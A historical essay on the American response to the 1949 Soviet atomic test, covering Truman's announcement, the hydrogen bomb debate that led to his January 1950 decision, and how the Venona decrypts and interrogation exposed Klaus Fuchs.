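Of the twenty days between the first filter and the statement, the scientific work up to the panel's finding took sixteen and the political hesitation only four.

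### The statement and the Soviet reply

Truman's text, published as *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), is five short paragraphs long. In the second, he announced that the government had evidence of a recent "atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union. He did not call it a bomb or a weapon. Hewlett and Duncan suggest that the word "explosion" may reflect his remaining doubts about the panel's report. Few others took the distinction seriously. Acheson told reporters that afternoon that he was assuming it was a weapon, according to the *Greymouth Evening Star*'s *American Policy* (1949). Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that an atomic explosion needs a critical mass of fuel, and that anyone who assembles and detonates one has in effect made a bomb.

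Truman also left out the date, the place and any hint of how the Americans knew. Johnson refused to tell reporters when or where the test took place. The government continued this practice. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a later Soviet test, which the White House announced in 1951, quotes a similar statement about keeping the public informed and a warning that further details would harm national security. But the Soviets soon learned from spies in the British embassy how the Americans had detected the first test.

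The rest of the statement was meant to calm people. Truman recalled saying in 1945 that other countries could catch up, and declaring with the British and Canadian leaders that year that no nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons. He ended by calling again for international control. He also claimed that the government had "always" taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account. That was true of its general policy but much less true of its plans. In October, the head of Los Alamos and one of his deputies acknowledged that the laboratory had not planned its work around a Soviet bomb as early as 1949.

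Moscow said nothing for more than 24 hours. Then TASS, the Soviet news agency, issued a communiqué, which *Time*'s *Atomic Age The Other Bomb* quotes. TASS suggested that the West might have noticed "large-scale blasting" for canals, mines, roads and hydroelectric stations. It added that Vyacheslav Molotov, then foreign minister, had announced in 1947 that the Soviet Union had mastered the secret of atomic energy. TASS avoided admitting to the test while implying that the country had possessed the bomb for two years. But the Soviet Union had just used the plutonium from its first core, and it had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

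The two governments were vague for largely unrelated reasons. Truman wanted to protect a detection method and avoid alarm. The Soviets had hoped to hide the test, and once that failed, they had an interest in looking stronger than they were. Neither government told the public how many bombs the Soviet Union had, the most important fact for judging the danger.

### How people took the news

American newspapers were mostly restrained. Many quoted General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Groves, who both said the news was not alarming. The press generally thought the Soviets had succeeded about two years earlier than expected. According to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* (1999), Thomas Dewey, the Republican whom Truman had beaten in 1948, saw no reason for "hysteria or fright" but warned that New York might be bombed that day, the next month or the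 next year. These are the public reactions of editors and politicians, and ordinary readers may have been less calm.

Britain and Canada issued their own statements at the same time as Truman. Elsewhere in Europe, people asked what an American guarantee was now worth. Charles de Gaulle declared that the Atlantic pact, less than six months old, had lost most of its effectiveness. *Le Monde* thought that Europe would have to fend for itself. Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had helped discover fission, expected no war if both sides had the bomb. *Time* reported the opposite view from an Istanbul taxi driver, who argued that the Russians had been afraid to fight while only the Americans had it. The magazine itself thought that the common danger would unite the West, and that the United States needed only to do what it was already doing, "better and faster".

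People took the announcement seriously because Truman made it. On July 25 the French weekly *Samedi-Soir* had reported that the Soviets had successfully tested a bomb in Siberia on July 10. The story was false, since the first test was still weeks away, and the press remembered it only after Truman's statement.

Members of Congress reacted more strongly in private than in public. McMahon told reporters that the whole American program had rested on the expectation that another country would get the bomb, and that he saw no need to change the atomic law that session. But when Webster briefed the Joint Committee on the morning of September 23, its members were shocked, and there was vague talk of military reprisals. When thunder clapped outside, someone exclaimed, "My God, that must be Number Two!" and the laughter broke the tension.

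On October 17 the committee questioned Hillenkoetter in closed session about the CIA's forecasts. He insisted that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months" and had not been taken by surprise. The error was that small only when measured from the earliest date the agency had considered possible. Senator Eugene Millikin called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate". Congressman Chet Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries.

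At the same hearing, Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have found the best way to build a bomb "without a little assistance". Hillenkoetter answered that Soviet science was very good. This exchange, four months before the arrest of Fuchs, was the closest the committee came to the truth. In public, people usually suspected that Germans had helped. The *Greymouth Evening Star*'s *Russia And Atom Bomb* (1949) reported that a senior American officer in Frankfurt thought German experts, equipment and uranium ore had helped the Soviets build the bomb, and he was right about the ore.

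In the autumn of 1949, before the theft was disclosed, several scientists saw the Soviet bomb as a reason for less secrecy. The disclosure soon made that view much harder to defend and turned the bomb into an argument for more secrecy. Harold Urey, a chemist who had worked on separating uranium isotopes for the bomb, said that the excessive worry about atomic secrets now looked foolish, because "other scientists can do what we do" (the interview is in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive). Glenn Seaborg, a member of the GAC, argued in private that secrecy had hampered American scientists and cooperation with Britain more than it had slowed the Russians. Oppenheimer summed up the committee's hope that the Soviet success would lead to a more rational security policy.

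### The production expansion and what the announcement added

On October 19, Truman approved new plants to make more plutonium and enriched uranium, the first large decision after the announcement. The proposal predated the Soviet test, although the approval looks like a response to it.

In April 1949 Truman approved a production program and learned that the Joint Chiefs were working on higher targets. In a letter sent to the departments in late July (*President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council* (1949)), he said he expected the military to propose a very substantial increase. The military wanted to reach the new targets by January 1, 1956, and Truman estimated that the new plants would cost about $300 million, plus $60 million a year to run. He asked the Secretaries of State and Defense and the chairman of the AEC whether the expansion was necessary, whether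 the budget could support it, and how such a visible acceleration would affect foreign relations.

*Tripartite Negotiations Chronology* (Arneson, 1949) records a meeting on August 2 at which the diplomat George Kennan spoke of "an uneasy feeling" that the country was going down the atomic road too fast. Acheson gave him little support. By September 14 the staffs had a draft report favoring the expansion, though only the Defense Department had seen the evidence that it would improve national security. The draft mentioned the Soviet test only once, and cryptically.

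After the announcement, resistance faded. Lilienthal still disliked that the report accepted the Joint Chiefs' requirements without explanation, but on October 5 he reluctantly agreed to send it to Truman. The main projects were a water plant for a new reactor at Hanford, costing up to $30 million, and another addition to the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, costing up to $350 million. The total was somewhat above the July estimate, but the program was recognizably the same. The Soviet test seems to have made approval easier and perhaps quicker, but it probably did not decide the matter, because the military already wanted the plants and the only prominent doubter at the State Department was already alone.

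Publicity even delayed extra funding. Truman refused to ask Congress for more money in the last days of its session, partly because a hurried request would make his government look more alarmed than it was. The AEC had to begin with $30 million from its existing budget, which disappointed McMahon.

The military also began planning in secret for a Soviet bomb, as it would have done without any announcement. In early October, Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States and return home, and could reach targets farther east on one-way missions. The estimate was mainly about aircraft, as the Soviets had almost no atomic bombs. The Soviet bomb had already influenced policy before the public heard of it. The AEC discussed the expansion with the probable test in mind on September 14, and the GAC discussed the test's effect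 on weapons production on September 22, the day before the announcement.

The announcement added pressure for a visible response. On September 23, AEC commissioner Gordon Dean spoke to McMahon by telephone and then dictated a memorandum on the need for a tangible response. Dean thought the AEC was "in an unusual state of readiness", but he expected the public and the Joint Committee to demand specific proposals. Within a week, each of the AEC's division directors had listed work to speed up. Lilienthal told the Joint Committee that existing work should simply go faster. McMahon disagreed. He and his staff director, William Borden, had already been arguing for more atomic weapons, and the announcement gave them a better opportunity to make their case. McMahon had written to Johnson in support of more weapons on July 14, and he now argued that the country could never have enough of them. Borden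 complained that the United States had spent no more than a thirtieth of its military budget on nuclear weapons since the war.

The public announcement also let more people press for a response. If Truman had told only the Joint Committee, as the law seemed to require, McMahon could have argued for more weapons in private, but scientists outside the small group who already knew would have had nothing to react to. After the announcement, the physicist Edward Teller telephoned Oppenheimer to ask what he could do, and Oppenheimer told him, "Keep your shirt on." At Berkeley, the chemist Wendell Latimer began urging his colleagues to act.

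Truman probably could not have kept the test secret for long. Hundreds of people in three countries knew about it, and the Soviets could have announced it themselves at any time. The practical alternative to his statement was a leak days or weeks later, and the same people would have reacted to a rumor, with less reassurance from the government. His calm wording seems to have helped with the newspapers, but it did not satisfy Congress. On October 21 Oppenheimer wrote that the Joint Committee had "tried to find something tangible to chew on ever since September 23rd". By then its members had settled on the hydrogen bomb.

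## The hydrogen bomb debate, October 1949 to January 1950

In October 1949 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Super, work. Its energy would come from fusing nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at enormous speed, which for deuterium meant a temperature of about 400 million degrees. The designers wanted to ignite the deuterium with a fission bomb, but a fission bomb was not hot enough. They planned to add tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses with deuterium at a lower temperature and might give off enough heat to ignite the rest.

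Deuterium has no critical mass, so a designer could in theory make the explosion as large as he liked by adding more of this cheap fuel. The General Advisory Committee (1949) used estimates that a hydrogen bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of a fission bomb and destroy 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly than the energy because the radius of blast damage increases only with the cube root of the energy. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy reaches ten times as far and destroys a hundred times the area.

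Very few people were working on the hydrogen bomb. Teller had pursued the idea since 1942, but he now taught in Chicago and came to Los Alamos for the summers. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues there had planned the necessary calculations by early 1949, but they could not run them until John von Neumann finished building a computer at Princeton. On September 29 General James McCormack, who ran the AEC's military division, told the Joint Committee that the hydrogen bomb would take years to develop and might have to be carried by train or ship. Hewlett and Duncan report that when Truman's national security aide, Admiral Sidney Souers, raised the subject in early October, the President seemed never to have heard of it.

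### The campaign for a crash program

Lewis Strauss, the AEC commissioner who had pressed for a detection system in 1947, wanted a bolder response than the production expansion. In a memorandum to his fellow commissioners, drafted on September 30, he argued that the United States had had absolute superiority in atomic weapons until September 23, the day the Soviet test was announced, and now had only a relative lead, which would shrink. He thought only a "quantum jump" to the Super could restore the old position. In the version he sent on October 5, he proposed an effort "comparable, if necessary, to that which produced the first atomic weapons," as quoted in a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser.

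Strauss had lunch with Souers the same day. Souers took the matter to Truman, who wanted Strauss to force the issue up to the White House quickly. Strauss had also asked the AEC to consult the GAC, which helped bring about the GAC's report against his position.

He later told Truman that his memorandum had started the debate, but others had reached the same idea independently. McMahon's staff director, William Borden, had already called for a hydrogen bomb carried by a nuclear-powered airplane in a report that McMahon read to the Joint Committee on September 29. At Berkeley, Latimer feared that the Soviets would try to overtake the United States by going straight to the Super. On October 6 he told this to Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron and head of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory. Lawrence left for Los Alamos that evening with the physicist Luis Alvarez.

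Lawrence and Alvarez found that nobody there could design a bomb until Ulam's calculations and a first fusion experiment, which Teller proposed for 1951, had produced some results. Teller suggested that in the meantime they press the AEC to build a reactor to make tritium, which the Super would need in large amounts. On October 10 they had lunch with McMahon in Washington. Lilienthal, who saw them that afternoon, found their enthusiasm for the weapon distasteful. Lawrence then asked General Kenneth Nichols to help persuade the Joint Chiefs to issue a military requirement for the Super, which suggests that the chiefs had not yet issued one.

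On October 21 Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, a fellow member of the GAC, that the hydrogen bomb's technical prospects were not much better than seven years earlier. He was not sure that "the miserable thing" would work, or that it could reach a target "except by ox cart". He conceded that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, but it worried him that congressmen and officers had come to see it as the answer to the Soviet bomb.

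### The General Advisory Committee's report

The GAC met from October 28 to 30, with Glenn Seaborg away in Sweden. The AEC had asked the committee whether the commission should change its program to serve the common defense and, in particular, whether the country would use a Super if it had one. George Kennan spoke to the committee about the Soviet Union, and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, spoke about whether the weapon was feasible. General Bradley told the members that the Super's main advantage would be psychological.

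The General Advisory Committee called for more fissionable material, more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and a reactor that could make tritium among other things. It favored using small amounts of tritium to "boost" fission bombs if the tests planned for 1951 went well. It warned that only a full test could show whether a design for the Super worked, and that many tests might be necessary. Even so, it gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

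All eight members present opposed an all-out effort and hoped that the world could avoid these weapons, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex that called for an unconditional commitment never to build the Super. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" because its power had no limit. They believed that having it would turn world opinion against the United States, and that the country's large stock of fission bombs would be adequate for reprisal if the Soviets used a Super.

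Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, and the physicist I. I. Rabi signed a minority annex. They called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", language at least as strong as anything in the majority's text, but their proposal was more cautious. They wanted Truman to declare the weapon wrong and invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. They did not specify what the United States should do if Moscow refused to join.

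The committee was less united than its report suggested. Seaborg had written to Oppenheimer before the meeting that he would need good arguments before he had the courage to recommend against the Super, and nobody has established whether Oppenheimer told the others about the letter. Lilienthal had the impression that a substantial minority leaned toward the Super on the Saturday of the meeting, and he credited Conant with turning the committee against it.

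### The divided commission and the Joint Chiefs

The AEC usually followed the GAC on technical matters, but this time its five commissioners were divided. On November 9 they sent Truman a memorandum explaining their disagreement, published as Lilienthal (1949), *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. They did agree on the technical premises, including that the weapon had a better than even chance of working and would take at least three years to build. They also agreed that the Soviets knew the ideas and could probably build it in about the same time. Ships could deliver much larger bombs than aircraft, which they thought might leave the United States more exposed than the Soviet Union. They wrote that perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, though Strauss reported two weeks later that new studies put the number at many hundreds.

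Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, the physicist who had written the Smyth Report, advised against developing the Super "at this time". Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow first, through secret diplomatic channels, about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed, or seemed unlikely to succeed soon, they favored developing the Super, provided the military agreed. Dean objected to renouncing the weapon mainly because doing so would grant the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly".

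The three-to-two vote was less firm than it looks. Pike was still undecided six days before it. Smyth favored a negative decision partly because it was easier to reverse than a positive one, and he wanted an early review. When the Joint Committee questioned both men on January 27, neither would give his current view.

On November 18 Truman referred the question to the Special Committee of the National Security Council, which had handled the production expansion. Its members were Dean Acheson, Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. While the committee was getting started, the advocates wrote to the President or the Pentagon. McMahon wrote Truman a letter of some 5,000 words, dated November 21, predicting almost certain catastrophe if the Soviets got the Super first.

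The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) gave Louis Johnson their position on November 23. They wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviets to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that an American decision to abstain would not stop others from building it. They considered it imperative to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was feasible. If it was, they thought the weapon might deter war and would add flexibility to military plans. They judged that the country could afford it and that these considerations "decisively" outweighed the moral objections. The memorandum gives hardly any analysis to support its conclusions, and a month later the Defense Department's draft for the Special Committee did little more than repeat them.

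### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Strauss made the best case against restraint in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) of November 25. He argued that the Soviets had just shown their technical competence and had known the principle of the Super for years, so a project begun early might be well along. He did not expect "a government of atheists" to hold back on moral grounds, and he thought the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation. If the United States later changed its mind in a delicate situation, he warned, the change might look like a declaration of hostile intent. This last point counted especially against the GAC majority's position, because the United States could not quietly reconsider a promise never to build the weapon.

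The advocates were inferring what the Soviets would do and cited no intelligence about a Soviet hydrogen bomb project, but their opponents had weaker evidence. The GAC majority wrote that the Soviets were by no means certain to build a Super within a decade, only a month after Americans had learned that the CIA's forecast for the Soviet fission bomb was wrong by years. According to Bundy, Acheson talked with Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they thought the Soviets might follow an American example, and neither man ever gave solid reasons for this hope. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York says the opponents argued more modestly that the United States had to forgo the weapon before it could persuade anyone else to. That is plausible, but it does not make Soviet restraint likely.

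Fermi and Rabi's proposal depended less on trust. The detection system had just caught Joe-1, and all five AEC commissioners thought it would probably also catch a first Soviet test of a Super. Washington would therefore have learned something about Soviet intentions even if the pledge failed. No one asked the two men to develop the idea, and the Special Committee's staff did not study it. Bundy later argued that it could have become a ban on tests.

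### Did the United States need the weapon?

The GAC had a stronger argument when it doubted the military need for the Super. If fission bombs could already destroy most targets worth attacking, the United States could respond to a Soviet Super without one of its own. In early December Fermi added that the Super would have a special advantage only against heavy structures spread over a large area, and that there were few such targets. McMahon replied that even a few targets justified the weapon, because each Super would free many fission bombs for use elsewhere.

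McMahon's answer assumed that building Supers would not greatly reduce the number of fission bombs the country could make, but the need for tritium made this doubtful. Tritium is very rare in nature, so it has to be made in reactors, where lithium absorbs neutrons that could otherwise turn uranium into plutonium. Each neutron yields at most one atom of either material, and a plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, calculate that the neutrons for one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen fission bombs. Tritium also decays with a half-life of about twelve years, so a stockpile loses more than 5 percent a year and has to be continually replenished.

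Nobody knew how much tritium a Super would need. Paul Fine, an AEC physicist who studied the question that December, thought existing plants could supply a first experiment in 1951. Producing test quantities by 1952 might require new reactors costing $150 million. He concluded that unless the Supers were very large, they would destroy hardly more area than the fission bombs that the same materials and plants could produce. The Joint Chiefs had claimed that the Super would use ore and plants more efficiently, but only "in the high ranges of energy release". By both judgments, the Super would be economical only at very large sizes, for which there were few targets.

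The military never produced its own estimate to answer Fine. John Manley, the GAC's secretary, complained that the officers had seen no need for the weapon before September 23 and now avoided saying what it was worth. On February 2, two days after Truman's decision, Pike asked whether the military had a requirement for a hydrogen bomb. Robert LeBaron, Louis Johnson's deputy for atomic energy, answered that it did not yet have one.

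The advocates had a stronger case on the Super's political effects than on its military targets. A Soviet monopoly of the weapon, even if it had no military value, could have frightened the American public and European allies, and the GAC said little about that. R. Gordon Arneson's study for Acheson concluded that such a monopoly would severely damage American foreign policy as well as the country's military position. Bundy thinks that no president who had renounced the weapon could have survived politically after an apparent Soviet breakthrough.

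The moral argument also met serious replies. McMahon saw no moral line between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. Strauss pointed out that in June 1945 a panel including some current GAC members had called fusion reactions "one of the most important" subjects for study, with the prospect of increasing explosive power a thousandfold or more. The GAC could answer that the Super's power had no natural limit and that its destruction could not be confined to military targets. But American plans already relied on bombing cities with fission weapons, so the difference was one of degree.

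Both sides might have accepted a research program. In a January 13 paper, the Joint Chiefs wrote that they saw no need for a "crash" program and wanted to establish whether the weapon was feasible. Oliver Buckley, who had signed the majority annex, favored a thorough study as long as it was not "an hysterical all-out development". The obstacles were both political and technical. The GAC had warned that nobody could explore the Super fully without building and firing one, so a complete study would produce the weapon.

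### How the secret got out

The debate was secret and involved few people, and Truman wanted to keep it that way. The public knew about the Soviet bomb, but not that the government was considering a far more powerful weapon in response.

The first breach of secrecy came on November 1, on a New York television program. Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a member of the Joint Committee, was complaining about scientists who wanted to give away secrets. To illustrate, he said that they had already built a bomb six times as effective as the wartime one and wanted "one that has a thousand times the effect", as quoted in Robert Waithman's *What of the Night?* (1950). The press overlooked the remark until November 18, when Alfred Friendly of the *Washington Post*, who had obtained the script, published the story. Truman summoned McMahon and the Attorney General and told them to stop the leaks.

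The subject returned to the news in January. The columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop pieced together much of the story, and on January 15 Drew Pearson told his radio audience that Washington was absorbed in the question. Two days later James Reston gave a fairly accurate account on the front page of the *New York Times*, describing the issue as whether to make one last attempt at international control before going ahead with the bomb. According to Bundy, Truman was furious with the Alsops and decided to settle the matter before the discussion forced him to. By January 19 he had concluded that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense" and told Acheson that he hoped for an early report.

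In closed session on January 20, the Joint Committee came close to recommending the Super. On January 27 the financier Bernard Baruch, who had presented the American plan for international control in 1946, announced his support for the weapon, and Harold Urey spoke for it in New York that evening. Truman said at his press conference that he would have nothing to say until he had decided, which confirmed that a decision was pending. The Joint Committee met again on January 30 to draft its recommendation.

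Publicity made some options harder to choose. Dean's plan for a secret approach to Moscow and the wider review of military policy that Lilienthal wanted both required time and quiet. When Lilienthal argued for delay on January 26, Acheson answered that the pressure was now too great for calm study. Once newspapers had described the choice, a long silence could also look like weakness, and a refusal would have needed a public defense.

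Publicity seems to have brought the decision forward and made a public statement necessary, but it is much harder to show that it changed Truman's mind. Truman blamed the publicity, telling Lilienthal on January 31 that a quiet examination would have been possible without Senator Johnson's remark. This probably gives the senator too much credit. McMahon's committee was already demanding the Super in private, and the Joint Chiefs had supported it before the January stories. The Super's opponents failed to convince Acheson, the one undecided member of the Special Committee, for reasons that had little to do with newspapers. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", but suggests he had little doubt about the outcome.

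### The meetings of January 31

The Special Committee met only twice. Its first meeting, on December 22, ended in a quarrel over whether the Super was a technical question, as Louis Johnson and LeBaron held, or one about the whole purpose of American policy, as Lilienthal insisted. Acheson then dealt with Johnson and Lilienthal separately. By the second meeting, on the morning of January 31, he had a recommendation that Arneson had drafted.

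Under Arneson's draft, the AEC would determine whether the Super was feasible, at a pace it would set with the Defense Department, while the military worked on ways to deliver it. The President would announce that this work was under way but put off any decision on producing the weapon until his advisers had reviewed national policy.

Louis Johnson asked Acheson to delete the clause that put off production, and Acheson agreed. Johnson also wanted a shorter public statement, which the White House would hand to reporters so that Truman did not have to read it himself. Lilienthal secured wording making clear that the AEC would "continue" existing work and the government would keep examining everything that affected peace and security.

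He then dissented, saying that the moral question and international control were relevant but no longer central. He objected that the United States relied entirely on weapons of mass destruction to support its foreign policy, and that the government was about to deepen this reliance without examining it. He argued that civilian control meant little if the AEC could never question the military's assumptions. Acheson found little to disagree with but saw no workable alternative, because Congress would not wait.

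Louis Johnson had a 12:30 appointment with Truman, and the three men used it to get a decision at once. They went in at about 12:35 with Souers and his successor, and the meeting lasted seven minutes by Lilienthal's timing. Truman said he did not think the United States should ever use these weapons, but that Soviet behavior left him no choice but to make them. When Lilienthal began to explain his objections, Truman cut in with his remark about Senator Johnson and said he had to go ahead.

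Other versions of the conversation are more dramatic. In one that Bundy quotes from Acheson's atomic energy assistant, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", and everyone nodded. In Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*, Truman asked what the hell they were waiting for. The exact words are uncertain, but in all three versions he had made up his mind. According to Bundy, Truman approved the two-page recommendation without reading the analysis behind it.

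The White House released Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that afternoon. He had directed the AEC to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The next morning, the *New York Times* reported that he had ordered the hydrogen bomb built.

In the actual directive, a letter to Lilienthal dated January 31, 1950, Truman told the AEC to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible and left the scale and pace of the work to the AEC and the Defense Department. William Foster, acting Secretary of Defense, later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that the letter also ordered work on the bomb's ordnance and on aircraft or missiles to carry it. Truman did not authorize an all-out program or production for a stockpile, but he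 made no promise to hold production back, since Louis Johnson had removed the clause that would have done so.

Truman also ordered the policy review. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which resulted from it that spring, quotes his instruction to reexamine American objectives in light of the Soviet Union's probable fission bombs and possible hydrogen bombs. One question in the paper that recommended the review was whether a program to determine feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions. Acheson believed it largely would, because a government that had proved it could build the weapon would be under great pressure to do so. Lilienthal had wanted the review to come first.

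Lilienthal told the GAC that afternoon, and some members thought of resigning. He urged them not to leave so quickly that people would take it as a protest. Strauss, satisfied that the Super was under way, announced his own resignation the same day.

### Who in Washington knew about Fuchs

On January 27, four days before the decision, Fuchs signed a written confession at the War Office in London. He had attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946, so the Soviets might have learned about it from him. If Truman or his advisers had heard about the confession by January 31, the theft could have helped bring about the decision.

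Several accounts claim that the Fuchs case influenced Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. *The H-Bomb Delay* (*Time*, 1954) reports that the Special Committee "tensely" discussed whether the Soviets, briefed by Fuchs, had a head start. Coffey writes that Truman learned of the confession just days before the meeting. *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (History.com, 2010) lists Fuchs's exposure among the reasons for the decision. Hirsch and Mathews are more careful and leave open whether the case had any effect in January.

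*Time* and Coffey give no source for their claims, and both make mistakes in nearby passages. *Time*'s chronology accompanied an article on a partisan book that presented Teller as the father of the hydrogen bomb. It says the AEC split two to two with one member undecided, but the documents show a vote of three to two. It also says the Special Committee recommended "full speed ahead", but the documents show that the committee recommended testing feasibility. Coffey calls McMahon a conservative Republican, but he was a Democrat.

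The official history, however, suggests that Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal did not discuss Fuchs on January 31. Hewlett and Duncan describe the meeting in detail, including the changes each man asked for and Lilienthal's long dissent, but mention no discussion of Fuchs. That omission would be odd if the subject had come up, since the Soviet threat was the main argument for the Super and Lilienthal was the man who needed persuading. Hewlett and Duncan also write that the AEC's commissioners and general manager learned of Fuchs's treason on the morning of February 2. If they are right, Lilienthal cannot have discussed it two days earlier.

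Two other documents fit this date. FBI files cited in *The G-Men and the H-Bomb* show that on February 2 Strauss telephoned the bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, about the confession. In a February 3 note to Arneson, now in the Truman Library (1950), Acheson wrote that Fuchs's return to the United States in 1947 for talks at the AEC was "new to me on the Fuchs matter". He had heard of it from Stephen Early, Louis Johnson's deputy, who had also been at the January 31 meeting. The note shows that Acheson and Early were still passing on basic facts about the case three days after the decision, though it does not establish when either man first heard of it.

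The AEC's commissioners therefore almost certainly did not know about the confession on January 31, and the Special Committee very probably did not discuss it. It is less certain that Truman did not know, because the FBI or the British could have told the White House privately without telling the AEC, and investigators had suspected Fuchs since the previous autumn. But there is no good evidence that anyone did, and a warning about the confession would have come too late to explain his choice. He had accepted the Joint Chiefs' position by January 19, eight days before Fuchs signed the confession.

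## The Fuchs arrest and the all-out program, February to June 1950

When British investigators began questioning Fuchs in December 1949, they had a lead from Soviet cables but no witness against him and no stolen papers. American codebreakers had been working on the cables since February 1943 at Arlington Hall, an Army station in Virginia. Their program, later named Venona, remained officially secret until 1995.

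### How the cables led to Fuchs

Soviet clerks encrypted a cable in two steps. First they replaced each word with its number from a codebook. Then they added a random number, the key, digit by digit without carrying. The key came from a page of a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and the receiver had. If the key is truly random and nobody uses a page twice, an eavesdropper cannot break the message, because it could stand for any text of the same length.

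In early 1942, when the war was going badly, the Soviet manufacturer printed thousands of pages twice and bound the copies into different pads. Suppose one clerk adds the key 8954 to the code number 2731, digit by digit without carrying, and sends 0685, and another adds the same key to 4410 and sends 2364. A codebreaker who subtracts the second message from the first, digit by digit without borrowing, gets 8321, which is also the difference between the two code numbers because the key cancels out. He still has to work out what the numbers mean, but common words and phrases recur, and with enough pairs of messages he can start to identify them.

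The Army's codebreakers noticed the duplicate pages in 1943. Starting in 1946, the linguist Meredith Gardner reconstructed parts of the codebook that Soviet intelligence had used. In December 1946 he read a 1944 cable listing scientists on the bomb project. Progress was slow. The codebreakers eventually read at least parts of about half the intelligence cables that New York sent to Moscow in 1944, but very few from 1942 or 1945.

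In the June 1944 cable that exposed Fuchs, Soviet officers in New York reported that an agent code-named REST had delivered part of a technical paper on gaseous diffusion. The FBI found the paper, which Fuchs had written, in the late summer of 1949. Another cable mentioned the agent's sister, and Fuchs had a sister in Cambridge, Massachusetts. This evidence was strong but not conclusive, since a colleague could have handed over Fuchs's paper. Investigators also considered Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had brought Fuchs into the project, but he was innocent. By the time Truman announced the Soviet test in September, Fuchs was the main suspect.

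Prosecutors could not use the cables in court because a witness would have had to explain that the United States was reading Soviet messages. The decrypts were also weak evidence. They had gaps and used cover names, and a defense lawyer could have objected that nobody could cross-examine the Soviet officers who wrote them.

Keeping Venona secret was less useful than Western officials believed. William Weisband, a linguist at Arlington Hall, had probably told Soviet intelligence about the program by 1948. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, received briefings on it from the autumn of 1949. Moscow thus knew about it more than forty years before the American public did.

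### The confession and the trial

Without the cables, the British needed Fuchs to confess. That October he unintentionally gave them a reason to question him. He told the security officer at Harwell that his father was moving to Leipzig, in the Soviet zone of Germany, and asked whether this affected his own position.

MI5, the British security service, sent its interrogator James Skardon to question Fuchs on December 21. Skardon let Fuchs talk about his family and his past, then told him he was suspected of giving secrets to the Soviet Union while he was in New York. Fuchs denied it. Skardon could not say how he knew, and he had to avoid promising Fuchs anything in return for the truth, because an English court could reject a confession obtained that way. He came back on December 30 and January 13 but made no progress. Meanwhile, the director of Harwell told Fuchs he would have to leave because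 of his father's move.

Fuchs then asked to see Skardon again, and on January 24 he admitted that he had spied for the Soviet Union for years. He signed the written statement in London on January 27, and on January 30 he told Michael Perrin, an official of the British atomic project, what technical information he had passed. Police arrested him on February 2. The first news reports appeared on February 3, the day he was brought before a magistrate. On March 1 he pleaded guilty to four charges under the Official Secrets Act at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The hearing took about an hour and a half. The judge sentenced him to fourteen years, which was the maximum because the Soviet Union had been an ally rather than an enemy when he passed the secrets. Because he pleaded guilty, the prosecution never had to explain how the investigation had started.

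Fuchs's colleagues were stunned. According to an FBI summary, Bethe told agents he no longer knew whom he could trust. The physicist Edward Corson, who had worked with Fuchs during the war, sent him a telegram in jail saying he did not believe the charges. Martin Deutsch, another colleague from Los Alamos, was perhaps less surprised. He recalled a cocktail party at Peierls's home around Christmas 1948 where someone remarked that Fuchs had once belonged to the German Communist Party and that British security was looking into it.

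### Who learned something new

Moscow learned from the arrest that it had lost an agent and that he had talked, but Soviet scientists learned nothing about bombs from it because they had been using his reports for years. A week after the trial, TASS declared that the Soviet government had never heard of Fuchs. The espionage was news to the Western public, most members of Congress and allied governments, so any effect of the disclosure itself had to come through them.

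Hoover testified to the Joint Committee in closed session on February 6, and McMahon summarized the testimony for reporters the same day. According to *Charge Against Klaus Fuchs*, a New Zealand newspaper report of the summary in Papers Past, McMahon said there could be no doubt about the general extent of what Fuchs knew, and that this included the hydrogen bomb. Hoover had told the committee that the wartime project never told the FBI that Fuchs or the British mission was in the country, and that the bureau had not investigated any of the project's employees between March 1943 and January 1947. He asked for better security in secret work but conceded that too much concern with security could slow the work.

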